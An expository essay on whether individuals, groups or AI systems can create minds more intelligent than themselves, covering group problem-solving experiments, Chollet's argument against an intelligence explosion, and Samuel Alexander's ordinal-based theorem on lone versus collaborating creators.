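In a 1932 experiment, individuals and groups of four tried to solve reasoning problems. The groups succeeded much more often, though nobody solved the last two problems. Most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. The biologist John Maynard Smith made a similar observation about science in his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*. He wrote that scientists usually manage to be fiercely critical only of other people's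 ideas, but that this is enough because science is a social activity.

Adding people doesn't always help. In a 1952 experiment with problems like those in Twenty Questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. In a 1938 experiment, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Making a crossword is the closest of these tasks to design, though one result about crosswords is weak evidence about engineering. In a 2010 study using tasks that ranged from visual puzzles to negotiation, groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Their performance was more closely related to how well the members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence.

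All these experiments used small tasks that people can complete. None of them tested whether a group could answer every question about its own behaviour, so they provide no evidence that groups comprehend themselves in the demanding sense. Large groups often make things that no single member fully understands. AI Impacts gives the example of a pencil, which takes many processes to produce, each requiring skills that take a long time to learn. Division of labour makes the pencil possible because nobody has to learn them all.

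A commenter on the survey objects to calling corporations superintelligent, because corporations often persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see, and their share prices may jump when they stop. This is a fair objection to the label, but a group can make obvious mistakes and still build something that none of its members could build alone.

In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against an intelligence explosion by contrasting individuals with civilisation as a whole. He pointed out that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. Most of what people can do depends on things outside their brains, such as language, books, tools and earlier discoveries. Chollet therefore expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, over a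 long period. He thought a single such AI would be no more able than a single person to design something smarter than itself, and would become another contributor to civilisation's gradual progress.

This argument doesn't support the view that logic prevents people from building smarter minds, because Chollet expects civilisation to build them. His claim about individuals is an observation about the past, and nearly all of those billions of people lived before computers existed. An AI also wouldn't have to work alone. It could use the same books and tools as people, and its developers could run many copies that work together.

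Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to far surpass any individual person, but not an organisation with thousands of members. A large enough research organisation might build such a machine and still be more capable than it. So even if someone proved that no group can make anything more intelligent than itself, people might still be able to build the machine that Good predicted.

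## Lone creators, collaborators and Alexander's theorem

A group that pools its knowledge faces the same limit as a single designer, but real colleagues don't have to tell each other everything. Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found a limit on lone creators that collaborators may avoid by keeping secrets. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), he asks whether an AI can create a more intelligent AI and answers, "Not without outside help". His answer applies to idealised AI systems and one measure of intelligence, which uses ordinals instead of ordinary numbers.

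### Ordinals and the programs that name them

The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those. The ordinals ω², ω^ω and one called ε₀ are much further along. For any set of ordinals, there is a smallest ordinal greater than all of them. Counting up can go on forever, but every countdown ends after finitely many steps. For example, a countdown from ω has to start by jumping to some finite number, such as a million, and then has at most a million steps left.

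Alexander wanted a simple model of an AI that can write AIs. "A program that prints programs" is too weak, because the printed programs may not print anything themselves. "A program that prints programs that print programs" only postpones the problem by one generation. So he defined a class of programs by a rule that refers to the class itself. He calls its members Intuitive Ordinal Notations, or "notation programs" for short here:

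> A program is a notation program if and only if everything it prints is a notation program.

A program that stops at once without printing anything qualifies, because it prints nothing that could break the rule. Each notation program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints:

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The program for 0 | 1 |
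| Print the previous program | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that never stops | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
| Print the loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

The rule alone doesn't determine whether a program that prints only its own code belongs to the class. Alexander takes the smallest class that satisfies the rule, which excludes this program. If the program were included, its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

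An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program it knows to be a notation program. The score applies only to truthful agents, those that know only true things. Alexander counts a fact as known if the agent would list it when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. He also assumes that the agent draws every logical conclusion from what it knows.

No agent that is a computer program can recognise every notation program. If one could, some program could print them all and nothing else. That program would itself be a notation program, so it would have to print itself.

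### Why the creator scores higher

> If a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful, then X scores higher than Y.

The proof has four steps:

1. X writes a program P that simulates Y, tells the simulated Y to list every program it knows to be a notation program, and prints each one.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that P prints only notation programs.
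3. By the rule, X knows that P is a notation program too.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than those of all the programs Y recognises, which is Y's score. X recognises P, so X's score is greater than Y's.

X only has to paste Y's code into a simulator and reason about the resulting program, P. It never has to run P, so this works even if Y is far too slow or too large for X to simulate.

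For example, suppose Y recognises the programs for every finite ordinal, but no others. Y might check any one of these programs but lack the principle of induction, so it never concludes that they all pass. Y's score is ω. X writes P, which prints a program for every finite ordinal, so P's ordinal is ω. X knows that P is a notation program, so X scores at least ω + 1. If X can also work out what a simple print command does, it will recognise "print P", "print 'print P'" and so on, and its score will be at least ω·2.

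The theorem resembles Gödel's, but its proof doesn't use his kind of self-referential sentence. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a rigorous version for agents whose language doesn't even include addition or multiplication. The theorem also doesn't require the creator to have an opinion about its own truthfulness.

The theorem implies a limit that Reinhardt derived in 1985 by adapting Gödel's theorems. No truthful machine of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness, since it would then score higher than itself. An AI that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful.

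Carlson proved that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) shows that a machine can know exactly what its code is if it doesn't have to know that it is truthful.

### Lines of lone creators

Suppose each agent in a line creates the next and knows its code and that it is truthful. The agents' scores fall with every generation, so the line must end. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which says that no line of organisms can continue forever if each is the sole parent of the next. Darwin noticed that even plants that seem to fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others, for instance when a storm damages the part that normally shields their pollen.

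In the 2019 paper, Alexander used the theorem to argue for scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A system that designs another presumably knows its code. If it wants the new system to be highly intelligent, it should also make sure that the new system doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then know the new system's code and truthfulness, and so would rank above it on Alexander's measure of intelligence. On these assumptions, no system could design even one system more intelligent than itself. Readers who reject the measure still have to accept that a line of systems, each knowing the code and truthfulness of the next, must end, because that conclusion doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. Alexander concludes cautiously that an explosion, if not impossible, is "at least not a foregone conclusion".

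Alexander's argument is weak where it moves from wanting a truthful successor to knowing that one has made it. An engineer can aim to build a truthful successor and succeed without being able to prove that it is truthful. Alexander cites Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures, but the short Fermat program is a counterexample.

A successor may also learn things after its creation. Alexander replies that the successor has made only finitely many observations at any given moment, and someone could tell the designer what they were. But this compares the successor with a designer that has learned more since finishing the work. If the successor has read a mathematics textbook, the designer also has to know that the textbook is right. Without this added knowledge, the designer may well score lower than the successor.

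Whether a line must end also depends on what each creator has to know about its successor. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) surveys results about lines of formal systems in which each system proves something true about the next. Several of these results come from *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018).

| What each system proves about the next | Can the line go on forever? |
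|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes |
| It is right whenever it proves that a program halts | Yes |
| It is right whenever it proves that a program runs forever on some input | Not if a computer can list the systems |
| It is right whenever it proves that all sets of natural numbers have some arithmetical property | No |

The statement that something is a notation program is equivalent to a claim of the kind in the last row. The impossibility in Alexander (2020), *Self-referential theories*, likewise depends on the systems knowing a few basic facts about ordinals. If their language can't refer to ordinals in this way, some endless lines exist, although his proof doesn't construct one.

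An endless line of consistency proofs may seem surprising, because the obvious line, from S₃ to S₂ to S₁, runs out at PA. One way to avoid the end is to count down from a number that probably doesn't exist. Let k be the code number of the first proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZFC, if there is one, and let S₀ be PA. The nth system in the line consists of PA and this axiom:

> If k exists, then Sₖ₋ₙ is consistent.

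The nth system can prove that the next one is consistent by considering two cases:

1. Suppose k exists. The system can check that none of the numbers up to n is k, so the countdown hasn't run out. By its axiom, Sₖ₋ₙ is consistent. Sₖ₋ₙ proves everything the next system does, so the next system is consistent too.
2. Suppose k doesn't exist. Then ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all the axioms of the next system, so that system is consistent.

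If ZFC is consistent, the countdown never starts. A designer who can prove that a successor's system is consistent can also trust its proofs that particular programs never do particular things. So a lone creator could start an endless line of agents, each approving the next one's safety proofs of this kind, without violating Alexander's law.

The axioms are contrived, however, and Walsh notes that all known endless lines rely on similar tricks. A theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay also shows that PA can't prove that the pattern holds at every generation. The first creator could approve its own successor, but it would need more than PA to prove that all its descendants could do the same.

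### Two creators with secrets

Alexander's theorem requires the creator to know all of the successor's code. Suppose instead that two agents, X and X′, write Y together, each keeping their own part secret from the other. Neither knows all of Y's code, so the theorem doesn't apply to either of them, and Y may outrank both. Alexander argues that if X and X′ trust each other, both should be able to trust Y.

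For example, X might know that a certain program p is a notation program. X′ doesn't know this, but knows that if p is a notation program, then so is q, which stands for a larger ordinal than any X or X′ can name. Each writes what it knows into its own part of Y. Y combines the two facts and recognises q as a notation program, so it scores higher than either creator.

Alexander speculates that AI researchers who want robust systems should therefore build a variety of AIs that can collaborate. Anyone more worried about losing control might prefer to limit the variety. He suggests that if people made only one AI, the theorem would limit how far it could reproduce. That would be a weak safeguard, because an AI could ignore the limit by building successors without knowing whether they are truthful.

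The secrecy has to cover the code of X′ as well as that of Y, because if X knew the code of X′, it could work out what X′ was going to write. Alexander similarly argues that if a single creator, X₀, made both X and X′, and could infer Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, then Y scores lower than X₀. So the descendants of one AI can't use secrets to outrank it unless they acquire something it couldn't have inferred, such as information from the outside world.

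X and X′ also can't each know the other's code and truthfulness, because each would then score higher than the other. Since the scheme requires them to trust each other, at least one must not know the other's code. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander shows that infinitely many systems can know one another's codes, provided each asserts the truthfulness only of systems below it in a fixed ranking.

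Dan and Eve faced a similar restriction. Two consistent systems that contain PA can't prove each other consistent, even though a chain of consistency proofs can go on forever.

A secret must also be one that the partner can't get around by trying every possibility. Alexander points out that a lone creator gains nothing by picking Y at random from a finite list of candidates. If X knows that Y is truthful but not which candidate Y is, X must know that all of them are truthful, so X outranks them all.

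The same reasoning applies to some secrets. Suppose X′ knows that Y will be truthful whatever X writes, as long as X's part passes a certain automatic check. X′ can write a program that tries every part that passes, simulates each resulting version of Y, and prints all the notation programs that any of them recognises. X′ knows that this is itself a notation program, and its ordinal is at least Y's score. So X′ outranks Y without learning the secret. To avoid this, X′ has to take X's word for something that it couldn't replace with an automatic check, such as the truth of an axiom.

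### Trust without the code

It isn't obvious how X could know that X′ is truthful without seeing its code. A good track record is evidence, but it doesn't rule out a future mistake. The maker of X and X′ could tell each that the other is truthful. But if the maker knows this from their code, the maker may be a common ancestor of the kind that limits Y's score.

The maker could also build the trust in as an axiom. Alexander's definition of knowledge allows this, because an agent counts as knowing any true statement it would list, whatever its reason. Mutual trust of this kind need not lead to a contradiction. Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful but does not know which code it has, and two copies could trust each other in the same way.

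But if the axiom is false, the trust does harm. Alexander describes an agent that trusts an unreliable agent, repeats its false claim about an ordinal and so becomes "infected by error". In a joint project, the error would also end up in Y, and the secrecy would make it harder to find.

The limit returns once X and X′ show each other their secret parts. Both then know Y's full code, and they already knew that Y is truthful, so both outrank it. In the example with p and q, X would learn from X′ that q is a notation program and could then go further than Y.

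If the pair counts as a pooled group that draws joint conclusions, it knows Y's whole code and that Y is truthful, even before the members share anything. The theorem then applies to the group as it would to a lone creator, so the group outranks Y. Alexander's exception therefore lets a successor outrank each of its creators, but not the pooled group they form.

### What the score measures

One objection is that naming large ordinals isn't what most people mean by intelligence. Alexander doesn't claim that his measure is the only correct one, and he allows that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He defends the measure by arguing that a broadly capable AI should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including naming large ordinals.

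He also compares the ordinals to a ladder that no agent can climb to the top. Anyone who reaches a height by some technique can keep repeating it, but getting much higher requires a new idea, and finding one takes creativity, pattern-matching and the ability to generalise. The step from the programs for 0, 1 and 2 to the loop for ω is a simple example.

In separate research, Pakhomov and Walsh developed a similar measure for formal systems. They rank a system by the lower-ranked systems that it can prove correct about the kind of claim in the last row of the table. For a large class of systems, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, which logicians already use to measure a system's strength. For PA, that ordinal is ε₀, which Gentzen used to prove PA consistent. So a score based on ordinals is a reasonable measure of formal strength.

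It is a much worse measure of inventiveness. An agent could score high because someone had told it that a program for a huge ordinal is a notation program. Alexander gives the example of an agent that accepts ε₀ on the word of a trusted mathematics professor. In the theorem's proof, the creator also doesn't think of anything new about ordinals. It pastes Y's code into a simulator and counts whatever Y would find as its own result.

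This makes the theorem less surprising than it sounds. Someone who owns an encyclopedia and knows that every entry is true already has, in Alexander's idealised sense, all the knowledge in it, even if they have never opened it. They also know that all its entries are true, a fact that may not be in the encyclopedia itself. Similarly, a creator with unlimited time can extract everything its successor knows about ordinals from the successor's code, and can go one step further because it trusts the successor. A real creator, however, may never have time to extract any of this knowledge.

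Alexander accepts that the successor may be faster, better at solving problems and more useful in practice, but he warns that its knowledge must degenerate over the generations without outside help. He compares this to Kirby and Paris's hydra game, in which the hydra grows new heads whenever the player cuts one off but always dies in the end.

The comparison also shows that the limit may matter little, because some of these games last longer than any physical process could. The theorem doesn't determine when a line of creators has to end. An agent that scores ω² could be followed by a successor that scores ω·1,000,000,000, which leaves room for a billion more generations. Good's intelligence explosion might need only a few. If each generation were much better than the last at research and engineering, a falling score for knowledge of ordinals wouldn't prevent it.

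### When the creator doesn't know that the successor is truthful

Developers of trained networks meet only one of the theorem's two conditions. They have the code and weights, but they don't know that the model is truthful, and language models sometimes state false mathematics. An agent that mistakes some other program for a notation program has no score, because that program has no ordinal.

To apply his measure to less idealised agents, Alexander suggests ordering an agent to do nothing except state facts in a suitable language, then cutting off all its sensory inputs. Some agents might say nothing, or assert that 1 = 0 out of spite, and he admits that there is little to say about those. Well-behaved agents would get a score, but observers couldn't be sure which agents were well behaved, since an agent might make a false claim only after a very long time.

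A lone creator can also get round the limit if it doesn't know whether its successor is truthful. The theorem's proof depends only on what one agent knows about the other, not on which agent created the other. So X can build a successor Y that has all of X's knowledge, a copy of X's code, and the further belief that everything X knows is true. If X is truthful, that belief is true and Y is truthful too. Y then knows X's code and knows that X is truthful, so by Alexander's theorem Y scores higher than X.

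X needs no collaborator and knows all of Y's code, but it can't know that Y is truthful, because it would then also outrank Y. A designer who reasons in PA makes the same trade-off by adding Con(PA) to a successor's axioms. Both avoid the Löbian obstacle only by giving up the proof that the successor can be trusted.

Y can build its own successor in the same way, and so on without end. *Self-referential theories* describes an endless upward line of such systems, in which every system is truthful, knows the codes of all the others and asserts that all those below it are truthful. If the first agent in such a line is truthful, every later one is truthful and outranks its creator, although no creator can know this about its own successor.
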